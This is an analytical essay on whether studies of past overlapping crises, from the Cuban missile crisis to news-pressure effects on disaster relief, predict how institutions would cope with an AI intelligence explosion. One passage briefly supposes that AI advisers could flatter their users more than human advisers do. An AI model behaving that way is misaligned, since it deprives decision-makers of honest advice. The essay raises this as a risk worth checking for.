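# Does evidence from past overlapping crises apply to an intelligence explosion, when AI also changes those who respond?

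## The question, and the assumption that responders stay the same

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, and through it technology in general, far beyond past rates. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

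Researchers disagree about whether anything like an intelligence explosion has begun. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes the estimate and the objections that Anthropic redacted much of the supporting data and that its spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling at one company is far less than a tenfold speed-up of technology as a whole. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) also argues the sceptic's case. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports warnings from prominent AI researchers that the world is not ready for a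 rapid intelligence explosion.

If technology did speed up that much, new weapons, political disputes and economic shocks would probably arrive close together. Historians and social scientists have studied how leaders, agencies and newspapers coped with several crises at once. It is hard to predict from those studies how governments would do in an intelligence explosion, because the people dealing with the crises would also be using the AI behind them.

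A doctors' surgery in a bad flu winter has the same difficulty on a small scale. Suppose the staff can examine sixty patients a day properly, and ninety ask for an appointment. Some patients wait a week, some give up, and the doctors rush the rest. But flu also makes doctors and nurses ill, so the staff might be able to examine only forty. A manager who took patient numbers from this winter's forecast but staffing from last summer's rota would plan for a shortfall of thirty patients a day, when it might be fifty.

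The flu is the *driver*, the common cause of a set of problems. In an intelligence explosion, the driver is advanced AI. The *responders* are the people and institutions that must notice, understand and act on crises: leaders, advisers, agencies, courts and news media. *Load* is the number and difficulty of the problems that reach them in a given time, and *capacity* is the number of such problems they can handle adequately in that time. *Overload* is load above capacity, and it results in delay, neglect or worse decisions. The manager with last summer's rota made the *fixed-responder assumption*, that responders in the new setting have the same capacity and habits as those in the historical record. Because flu only removes staff, the manager clearly overestimated capacity. AI could add staff as well as remove them, so the same assumption could be wrong in either direction.

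### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) contains the best-known attempt to picture the load on responders. It imagines the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the first footprints on the moon appear in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year, and governments found the United Nations, the World Bank and NATO in less than eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, falls in late 1928. It lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

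MacAskill and Moorhouse think a speed-up of this size is likely because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In early 2025, the hardware available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of a given ability was growing about tenfold. Multiplying the two gives a population of AI researchers that grows 25-fold a year. They extrapolate that if these trends last until AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would then grow fast enough to pack a century of progress into less than a decade. The AI labour that speeds up the laboratories could, in principle, also work for responders such as ministries and newsrooms.

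MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner and people would make the same decisions. The difficulty comes from processes that don't speed up. Their main candidates are human thought, learning and conversation, and institutions with rigid timetables. They give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

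To bring out the difference in speed, they offer another version in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the full hundred years, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. The two versions are arithmetically the same. Everyone involved in the real crisis had about 217 waking hours over thirteen days, assuming 16 hours and 40 minutes awake each day. With only 100 waking minutes a day, they would have had just under 22 hours. They would also have had just under 22 if the crisis had lasted 31 hours and they had slept for the usual share of it.

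Both versions hold the responders fixed. The Kennedy of 1928 has the same brain, staff and tools as the Kennedy of 1962, but a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the comparison to show how fast events could move, and they relax the assumption when they discuss the real future. They write that superintelligent AI advisers "might help significantly", though the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They argue separately about which problems people can leave to later AI. So in their considered view, the advice improves while the decision-makers and institutional schedules stay the same. Someone who remembers only the 31-hour example will have a stricter assumption in mind than the one they defend.

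### What Robert Kennedy's remark is worth

MacAskill and Moorhouse base the claim that a faster crisis would have gone worse on the view of a participant, Robert Kennedy. He was attorney general, the president's brother and a member of ExComm, the president's advisory group for the crisis. In his posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy (1969) believed that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the course chosen would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse slightly misquote this as "far more risks". More importantly, they omit the start of the sentence, where Kennedy also supposes that the deliberations had become public. We therefore can't tell from his remark how much of the added risk he attributed to the short deadline and how much to press attention.

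Robert Kennedy's remark about twenty-four hours is one man's judgement about something that did not happen, and he was not a neutral witness. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, checked the memoir against transcripts of the secretly taped meetings and found that it inflates his role. On the first day, Tuesday 16 October, Kennedy favoured an invasion. He came round to a naval blockade on Thursday, partly because George Ball, the under secretary of state, had compared a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. This makes the memoir less reliable as history, but Kennedy's change of mind makes the remark more believable, because he knew that he would have backed an invasion if the decision had been due on Tuesday.

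Others who were there agreed with him. In a December 1962 interview (transcript held by The American Presidency Project), the president said that if he had had to act in the first twenty-four hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently. When he showed the evidence to members of Congress the following Monday, several of them proposed a different course, and he thought they would probably have agreed with him after the same five days of discussion. They are about as close to a comparison group as the episode offers, because they saw the same photographs but had no time to discuss them. The comparison is loose, since they were different people with different duties and the account of them is the president's own.

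Six senior officials, including Rusk and McNamara, wrote in Time's 1982 essay *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that a quick decision could well have carried a much higher risk of catastrophe. Allison, in *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports from Robert Kennedy's private papers that Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have chosen an air strike and then an invasion if forced to decide in the first 48 hours. These statements are not independent. Allison's evidence and the memoir both come from Robert Kennedy, and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put the memoir together and also signed the 1982 essay. Everyone involved also had a reason to praise a process they had run.

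We have better evidence about the first days than about what an attack would have led to. In George, Hall and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, the political scientist Alexander George writes that most of the advisers, and the president too, at first leaned towards an air strike, and that support for it declined over several days. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom the president consulted, still held in 1969 that a strike had been the right choice and that Kennedy had managed without one only through remarkable luck. Nobody can test whether he was right. A transcript of the first evening, in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, complicates the account of those first days. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was already describing a blockade that night, so a group in a hurry would have known of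 the option, if not the arguments for it. He also said that the president could order an air strike no earlier than Friday, for Saturday, so the armed forces, like the advisers, needed days.

So a rushed decision would quite likely have been a more violent one, *for those people with those tools*. How far that holds for other responders depends on how the group spent the thirteen days. Some of the time went on work that software could now shorten. Robert Kennedy describes analysts working through an evening on more than twenty-five miles of reconnaissance film. Some went on people changing their minds, as Kennedy did between Tuesday and Thursday, and it is unclear whether he would have changed his any sooner if a machine had produced Ball's analogy in the first minute. The president also deliberately gave Khrushchev longer to think, by moving the line at which the navy would intercept Soviet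 ships closer to Cuba and by letting a tanker through, and faster analysis in Washington would not have helped Khrushchev think any faster.

### Four ways the assumption can fail

AI could make responders more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists some of the means: forecasting systems that beat the best human forecasters, programs that check claims and arguments as people make them, and AI policy advisers that predict the effects of a measure before a government adopts it. To the extent that this happens, the historical record is too pessimistic a guide, because past responders had less help. But responders could still end up far worse off than before. If their load rose tenfold and their capacity threefold, a forecast that held capacity fixed would exaggerate the overload, but the load would still have outgrown their capacity.

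AI could also make responders less capable, in which case past crises are too optimistic a guide. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many fluent arguments for false claims, and they worry as much that people who know a machine can argue for anything may stop listening to good arguments too. On the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how the analysts really knew what the missiles were. Marshall Carter of the CIA could answer from the pictures, observed Soviet test firings and secret sources, and he assured the room that the missiles were not decoys. The discussion then moved on to what to do. If officials had also had to rule out forged images and choose between several confident AI analyses that contradicted each other, they might have spent the evening trying to establish what the missiles were.

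Responders could become different in kind. A ministry might keep its name while AI systems drafted, ranked and eventually made most of its decisions, a gradual handover that MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss. Institutions have changed this much before. Robert Kennedy wrote that the secretary of state of the 1960s shared little more than a title with his predecessor of thirty years earlier, who could handle all foreign business within one department. After a change like that, it is unclear how findings about the older institution apply to the new one. For example, Kennedy saw advisers bend their opinions towards what the president wished to hear, which he thought was a serious danger. An AI adviser could flatter its user more than any cabinet officer would, or it could press its user to reconsider, depending on how its makers had designed it. Kennedy's observation is a reason to check AI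 advisers for flattery, but it can't be used to estimate how common flattery would be or to predict faults that no human adviser ever had.

The remaining possibility is that responders change unevenly, with some gaining long before others. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public, and they leave open whether superintelligent advice would reach many people or only the heads of a few AI companies. When gains are this uneven, average capacity is a misleading measure. Suppose an AI company, its lobbyists and a hostile government all work five times faster while the regulator works as before. Average capacity has risen a great deal, but the regulator is in more trouble than any forecast that assumes responders stay the same would suggest, because it now faces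 more filings, products and emergencies each week. If the regulator got AI help first, the same average could go with a calmer period than history would predict. A forecaster therefore needs to know who gets the help and when, which no record of past crises contains.

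## What studies of past overload found, and what they held constant

Some of the best evidence on overload comes from American aid after natural disasters abroad. The responders are television newsrooms, which choose which disasters to cover, and the officials who grant relief. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) describes two storms in India, about a year apart, that each affected some 40,000 people. The first storm killed 250. American networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which entitled the victims to relief. The second storm, in May 1999, killed 278. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the networks covered the shooting instead of the storm. The ambassador did not declare a disaster, and the victims got no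 relief from the US government.

### Disasters that competed with the Olympics

Two storms could differ in many ways, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered roughly one in ten of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be a poor way to measure the effect of coverage, because a terrible earthquake attracts both coverage and aid. Politicians who already mean to help may also tip off reporters. To isolate the effect, Eisensee and Strömberg used other news, which changed how much coverage a disaster got but had nothing to do with how badly the victims needed help.

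They measured other news in two ways. The first was the timing of the 18 Olympic Games in the period, when the networks ran an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day. The second, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in October 1995, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme. Neither measure was significantly related to the number of people killed or affected. They also controlled for the month, because storms and slow news are both seasonal, and for the year, country and type of disaster.

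During the Olympics, a disaster's chance of making the news was about 5 percentage points lower than at other times, and its chance of receiving relief was about 6 points lower. When the top three news stories took 2.4 minutes longer than usual, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster at the highest news pressure had to kill about six times as many as one at the lowest.

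If the Olympics reduce relief only by reducing news coverage, dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage on relief. With the Olympics alone, this calculation implies that a news story raises the chance of relief by about 110 percentage points. That is impossible, so either chance has inflated the figure or the Games also affect relief in some other way. With news pressure alone, the estimate is 74 points. Using both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate an effect of about 68 points, with a standard error of 25. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 19 points to more than 100, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

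The 68 points also apply only to marginally newsworthy disasters, which get on air in a quiet week but not in a busy one. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to get relief whatever else was on the news, and a small landslide would probably have got none in any week. The disasters that lost relief because of the Olympics were the middling ones. In an intelligence explosion, then, the problems most at risk of neglect might be moderately serious ones that a government would have dealt with in a calmer year. The data don't show what happens when several very large crises compete.

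Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" but found that a disaster was about 7 per cent *more* likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They did not estimate the effect on relief, because a recent disaster could influence officials directly. Still, a forecast that only counts crises will be wrong if, for example, a second cyberattack gets more attention because reporters have just learned to explain the first.

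### Where the shortage was

Eisensee and Strömberg consider the objection that a big story might distract officials as well as newsrooms. To test it, they dropped the third of disasters with the highest news pressure in each year, since officials are unlikely to declare a disaster just because there is little other news. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, though with fewer cases some of the estimates behind it lost significance. They also dropped the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had caused political disputes, and the link between the Olympics and relief stayed as strong. For most of the period, a declaration only allowed the ambassador to spend up to $25,000, and it's hard to believe that embassies were too busy during the Olympics to make such a small decision.

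So the shortage was probably in the newsroom, and relief officials then neglected the disasters that the news had left out. This effect depended on several features of the responders. The ABC, CBS and NBC evening news lasted half an hour, so a new story had to push out an old one. Most Americans relied on television for national and international news (82 per cent named it as a main source in January 2002). Officials also cared about what viewers saw, though Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish why. Viewers may have lobbied for aid, politicians may have wanted good publicity, or officials may have taken a news story as a sign that the public thought a disaster important. An AI system that summarised every flood and storm for an ambassador would help if the ambassador had trouble finding out about them, but would make little difference if the ambassador was acting for publicity.

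Eisensee and Strömberg left the most extreme day in the records out of their analysis. On 11 September 2001 the networks abandoned the half-hour format, and the top three stories ran for 90 minutes. Treating that day as missing data was sensible for their purpose, but it means their estimates describe only newsrooms that kept to their normal limits. Even without AI, the assumption that responders stay fixed failed under extreme load, which is the case that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

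### News without a time limit

A news website can always add another article, so online coverage should be much more even if the half-hour limit was the main reason some kinds of disaster got so little coverage. In *Uneven patterns of cross-border media coverage following natural disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2026) examined about 135 million articles published between 2016 and 2023 by 466 online news sources in 123 countries. For 2,662 disasters, they estimated how much more than usual the sources in another country wrote about the affected country in the three days after the disaster.

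Coverage was still very uneven. The average increase in coverage after an earthquake was about eleven times the increase after a flood, and droughts produced no measurable increase. The American networks had shown a similar preference decades earlier. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. By their estimate, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every death in a volcanic disaster to have the same chance of coverage.

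Coverage depends on how close the outlet's country is to the disaster, as well as on how dramatic the disaster is. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that German outlets would give a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy. Indian outlets would give a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh as much as one that killed 100 in Italy. Only disasters that killed 100 people or more got significantly more coverage than those that killed fewer than ten. That threshold is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study used a different set of 3,769 disasters and found a lower one. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025) put it at about 20 deaths. In both versions, earthquakes got far more coverage than floods and droughts.

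News coverage still favours sudden, dramatic and nearby disasters even though it is no longer confined to a half-hour broadcast, so a shortage of airtime can't have been the main cause of that preference. Fetzer and Garg did not test whether a disaster still loses coverage when it happens during the Olympics. The type, length and death toll of a disaster, together with the ties between the two countries, explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in their data. Competition from other news could account for some of the rest. Websites aren't limited by airtime, but they do have a limited number of reporters, and their readers have limited time.

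With AI, an article about every flood could cost very little to write, so the number of reports could rise greatly even if people's reading choices stayed the same. Cheap space on the internet did not even out the coverage, so cheap writing may not either, though nobody can be sure from data that end in 2023, before AI had much of a role in most newsrooms.

### Acting while others are distracted

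The neglect described so far was unintentional, but people who want to avoid attention can take advantage of a busy day. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, the British political adviser Jo Moore wrote to her superiors that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury" (Zhuravskaya 2017, *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*).

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, looked for the same behaviour in a war. They compared daily records of Israeli and Palestinian attacks between 2000 and 2011 with evening news in the United States, whose support mattered greatly to Israel. They measured news pressure much as Eisensee and Strömberg had, but left out stories about Israel or the Palestinians. They also listed 159 days when busy news was predictable because of American elections, presidential inaugurations, important primaries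 or the football World Cup. Deadly Israeli attacks took place on 53.2 per cent of these days and 38.7 per cent of other days, and the death toll was about one and a half times as high on the listed days. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

Durante and Zhuravskaya ran further tests of whether the Israeli military was choosing its days, because matching dates alone don't prove intent. Israeli attacks did not increase around natural disasters in the United States, which also filled the news but which planners could not have predicted. Targeted killings of militant leaders, which the army regarded as too urgent to postpone, did not vary with American news either. Attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, did vary with it, while attacks with light weapons did not. The timing of attacks also matched the news expected on the *following* day. Analysts who coded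 NBC and CNN coverage for the study found that reports on the day after an attack contained more funerals and more personal stories about civilian victims.

Together, these checks make deliberate timing the most likely explanation. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, then about to become the Israeli chief of staff, also said that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph. That shows planning around cameras, though not around other news. Some of the comparisons are weak. For example, the difference between attacks in crowded and sparsely populated areas was not statistically significant. Durante and Zhuravskaya also could not tell whether busy news led to more attacks in total or only moved attacks from one day to another.

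For an intelligence explosion, the important condition is that the planners knew the busy days in advance. If most of the big stories were surprises, this kind of timing would be harder. But if every day were as crowded with news as an American election day, planners wouldn't have to wait for a busy one. A government could use AI to predict when the public will be distracted, and a human rights group could use it to record attacks and bring them up again in a quieter week.

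Members of the US Congress also seem to behave differently when the public's attention is elsewhere. In *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) studied House of Representatives votes on 1,525 bills for which they knew the position of at least one interest group. For each bill, they worked out whether each member had received more money from groups in favour or groups against. One member, for example, had received $254,050 from groups in favour of a bill on car loans and $1,000 from groups against it, so a vote in favour counted as a vote with his donors. Members voted with their main donors about 81 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that donations influence votes, because groups tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

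Kaplan and colleagues then compared votes just before and just after 200 sudden natural disasters in the United States. On the day of a disaster, the evening news cut its coverage of politics by about 0.6 minutes, and coverage took about three days to recover. The link between donations and votes became much stronger on the day of the disaster and the day after. The coefficient for this link was about 0.020 on an ordinary day and rose by 0.035 on the day of a disaster. The link also strengthened among members whose states the disaster had not touched, so damage at home can't explain the change.

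Kaplan and colleagues found no jump in the number of votes after a disaster, and no more donor money behind the bills that came up, which suggests that party leaders weren't using the distraction to hold awkward votes. Members whose donors opposed a bill also became more likely to vote against it. That is hard to explain if leaders were adding disaster relief to bills, which would make everyone more willing to vote for them. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, found a similar effect in 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018. They attribute it mostly to short-term opportunism by members and less to the scheduling of votes. Their work is less of an independent confirmation than it looks, because the two teams used nearly the same sources of data.

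Kaplan and colleagues treat the evening news as a stand-in for attention in general, including local newspapers and conversations, which they did not measure. The loss of 0.6 minutes of television seems too small to change anyone's vote by itself, especially as the votes stay on the public record. Their preferred explanation is that members feel less closely watched. But a disaster might also keep members and their staff busy, even in states it did not hit, and they may then rely on the advice of lobbyists they know. How AI could help depends on the explanation. Software that checks every vote against a member's donations could help if the problem is a lack of scrutiny and voters take an interest in the results, while AI that could read the bill would be more useful if members' offices are short of staff time.

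### When leaders take one issue at a time

Governments also run short of attention. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that a government can work on many problems at once as long as specialised committees and agencies deal with them. A problem that needs the president or the leaders of Congress has to wait, because they can only take up a few matters at a time. Meanwhile, the agencies carry on much as they did the year before. By the time leaders take up the problem, warnings have accumulated, and the government makes a large change all at once.

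Jones and Baumgartner's main evidence is the yearly change in each category of American federal spending since the Second World War. There are far more tiny changes and many more enormous ones than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones. The changes would roughly follow a bell curve if officials took in many independent signals about the world and adjusted spending in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner conclude that governments ignore most problems most of the time and then overreact to a few.

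The same pattern could appear even if leaders noticed everything. An American spending bill needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so pressure for a change may have to build for years before the change can pass. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge this and think limited attention and slow institutions both contribute. We don't know how much each contributes, which is a serious gap here because AI might help with one and not the other. AI could reduce the reading and sorting that leaders and their staff have to do, and a bigger or faster staff could settle more problems before they reach leaders. But AI would not reduce the number of votes a bill needs, so if the rules cause most of the delay, better-informed leaders would still act late.

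### Hungary and Suez, 1956

Spending figures are little help in understanding how a leader copes with two emergencies in the same week, as President Eisenhower had to in the autumn of 1956. On 23 October an uprising against Soviet domination began in Budapest. On 29 October Israel invaded Egypt, by secret agreement with Britain and France, and two days later British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt as part of a plan to retake the Suez Canal. On 1 November the Hungarian prime minister, Imre Nagy, declared his country neutral and appealed to the United Nations. The Security Council discussed Hungary on 2 and 3 November without voting, and on 4 November Soviet tanks attacked Budapest. By then John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, was in hospital for cancer surgery, and the presidential election was two days away.

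This looks like a plain case of overload. According to the minutes of the National Security Council meeting on 1 November, Eisenhower said he wanted to concentrate on the Middle East and not discuss Eastern Europe beyond the intelligence briefing. Nagy's appeal therefore arrived on a day when the president had already set aside discussion of Hungary. The United Nations had trouble too, because two of the Security Council's permanent members were attacking Egypt and a third was about to attack Hungary.

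But the order of events counts against overload as the main explanation. On 27 October, two days before Israel attacked, Dulles tried to reassure the Soviet leaders by saying in a public speech that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. Eisenhower feared that sending troops could start a world war, and Hungary had no border with any member of NATO. The United States had in effect already decided not to fight for Hungary when the Suez crisis began to take up officials' time. More staff and faster analysis would probably have led to the same decision. Overload may explain why the diplomacy of 1 to 3 November was so slow, and quicker diplomacy might have helped Nagy, but there is no good way to test that.

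The two crises also affected each other in a way that had little to do with workload. On 30 October the Soviet leadership was inclined to withdraw its troops from Hungary and negotiate, but on 31 October it decided to invade. Nikita Khrushchev argued to his colleagues that leaving Hungary would look weak while the Western powers were attacking Egypt. Historians disagree about how much this argument influenced the decision, because the Hungarian government was also losing control of events and moving towards a multi-party system. To the extent that Suez did influence the decision, it did harm by changing what was at stake in Hungary, a problem that responders with unlimited time would also have faced.

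### What the findings assume about the responders

The table lists the features of responders that each finding depends on, and the last column shows whether AI could change them. Such a change might make the overload better or worse.

| Finding | Mechanism | Responder feature assumed | Could AI alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters during busy news periods got less coverage (Eisensee and Strömberg) | Other stories pushed them off the air | Fixed broadcast minutes | Yes, and websites had already removed the limit. Viewers' time stays limited. |
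| Disasters without coverage got less relief (Eisensee and Strömberg) | Officials responded to what the public saw | Officials who learn of disasters from the news, or who want publicity | Yes, if they lack information. Probably not, if they want publicity. |
| Dramatic and nearby disasters got more coverage online (Fetzer and Garg) | Probably the interests of editors and readers | Human taste and social ties | Unclear. Cheaper articles need not change what people read. |
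| Israeli attacks were more frequent on predictably busy news days (Durante and Zhuravskaya) | Planners chose days when Americans were distracted | A public that follows few stories at once, and a news calendar known in advance | Partly. AI could help planners predict distraction and help observers keep records. |
| House members sided more with donors after disasters (Kaplan and colleagues) | Less scrutiny, or possibly busier offices | Few people checking votes, and a small staff | Yes for checking and staff work. Voters may still take no interest. |
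| Federal spending barely changed for years, then jumped (Jones and Baumgartner) | Problems waited for leaders, and rules delayed action | Human reading speed, size of staff, a few leaders' attention, voting rules | Yes for reading and staff work. Leaders' attention only if they delegate more, and voting rules only if people change them. |
| The United States gave Hungary little help in 1956 | Mainly fear of a wider war, with some overload | A single leader's attention | Partly, but this was probably not the main cause. |

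## The theory of when a finding carries over to a new setting

Many of the findings on overload depend on features of responders that AI could alter. That is a reason to doubt them, but we can't tell from it which ones would fail in an intelligence explosion. Economists had a similar dispute in the 1970s over whether past data on inflation could be used to predict the effects of a new policy.

### The Lucas critique

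In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment in several countries tended to be low when inflation was high. Economists called this relation the Phillips curve, and many concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas showed how the curve could fit past data well and still wrongly predict the effects of such a policy.

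In his model, sellers see the price of their own product at once but learn about prices in general only later. When their own price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether everything has become dearer, which isn't. They have to guess from experience. In simplified form, the result is:

output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

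The number k measures how strongly sellers react to a surprise. Suppose k is 0.5 and sellers expect inflation of 2 per cent, but it turns out to be 6 per cent. Output then rises 2 per cent above normal. An economist with data from years when everyone expected 2 per cent would find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government aims for 6 per cent every year, sellers come to expect it, the two inflation terms cancel, and the extra output disappears. The value of k can also change, because sellers who have seen the general price level vary a lot have less reason to take a rise in their own price as a sign of higher demand.

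Economists call the general argument the Lucas critique. People base their decisions partly on the conditions they expect, so a new policy changes how they respond as well as affecting the economy directly. A relation estimated under the old policy reflects only their old responses.

The resulting error can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, which economists had studied as if firms thought it permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, switching it on would raise investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. If governments offered it often but always withdrew it quickly, the increase would be about 7 times the standard estimate. He warned that he had assumed firms adjust their equipment fully within a year,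 and that a more realistic delay would probably reduce both figures somewhat.

Some of the behaviour in the overload studies is like this. Israeli attacks were more frequent on days when planners could foresee busy news, but not around natural disasters, which they couldn't foresee. Someone who had studied only the disasters would have concluded that busy news did not affect the timing of attacks.

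AI would also change what responders can do, which is separate from what they expect. Lucas mentions technological change only in passing. He thought its effects on production probably followed a random walk, in which each unpredictable change adds to the ones before. If so, forecasts become less reliable over longer periods, and a model that predicts the next quarter well may be worthless for the next decade. By the same reasoning, findings about past responders could remain useful through a few more years of gradual AI adoption but be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion.

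Lucas thought economists had some chance of working out how people will adapt to a government policy if the government announces a clear rule and people understand it. He saw little hope of predicting their response to a series of decisions that follow no announced pattern. The spread of AI through ministries and newsrooms looks more like such a series than a clear rule.

### Did the relations actually break?

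Lucas argued mainly from theory. Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s rejected his critique as a general principle and used data to test whether it mattered in practice, according to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues.

The usual test compares an equation before and after a clear change in policy, such as a central bank setting interest rates by a different rule. An economist might take an equation that uses the interest rate to predict how much money people hold, and check whether its coefficients stayed the same. If they did, people did not alter their behaviour in the way Lucas feared, and econometricians call the interest rate *super exogenous* in that equation. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998) discuss this property in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, which considers when economic models are reliable enough to guide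 policy.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique in them. Their own tests on the demand for money in Britain also gave evidence against it. A later statistical review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that the apparent support for the critique disappeared once the reviewer discounted models with questionable specifications.

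So a relation that could break may still hold. The argument that the historical record doesn't apply because AI will change the responders is like Lucas's, and it needs evidence that the change affects the particular finding.

However, the tests detect some breaks better than others. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, is sceptical of the critique and argues that forecasts usually fail because the average level of a variable has shifted, not because people have begun to react differently. But he also simulated a two-variable economy over 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that governed how the variables affected each other. Standard tests detected this change less than 25 per cent of the time because the averages had stayed the same.

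Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found the same weakness in a more realistic setting. They simulated an American economy in which the central bank responds weakly to inflation at first and then strongly, as the Federal Reserve did from about 1980. They ran the simulation 20,000 times, with 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after. A standard test detected the break in the equations for output and inflation in at most 10 per cent of runs. The test assumes that random errors are equally large in both periods, but the new policy had made them much smaller. Correcting for this raised the detection rate about fivefold. It also revealed breaks in real American data that the standard test had missed.

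The simulated people form expectations as Lucas assumed, so the simulations can't test whether real people do, but they show that many of the earlier studies could have missed a real break. Lubik and Surico also note that some policy changes may be too modest to alter behaviour noticeably. That explanation would offer little reassurance about an intelligence explosion, which is expected to bring large changes.

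For overload, the nearest thing to such a test is the move from half-hour broadcasts to news websites. The preference for earthquakes over floods and droughts persisted after that move. Hendry's result suggests that, with AI, an agency could become much worse at handling a sudden surge while making no more mistakes than before in ordinary weeks. Its managers would soon notice if those ordinary mistakes doubled, but they might not find out about the weaker surge response until a surge came.

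### A formula for carrying a result over

A test for a break needs data from after the change, and nobody has data from an intelligence explosion. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead ask what we would have to assume to apply a result to a new population. They complain that researchers like to list threats to a result, which makes them look prudent, but rarely state the assumptions under which the result would apply elsewhere.

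They start with a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. Doctors in New York want to know what it would do there, but New Yorkers in the example are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the doctors can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by the number of New Yorkers of that age. As a formula, this is:

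P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- P is a probability in the place where the study was done, and P* is a probability in the new place. The asterisk is only a label.
- y is the outcome, such as recovery.
- do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment. Simply observing people who chose the treatment would be different, because they may have been healthier or sicker to begin with.
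- z is the characteristic that differs between the two places, here age.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome among people of age z who get the treatment, as measured in Los Angeles.
- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are of age z.
- Σz means that we multiply the two for every age and add up the results.

For overload, x could be the load on responders, y a serious error, and z the responders' capacity. In the table's invented example, a surge doubles everyone's load.

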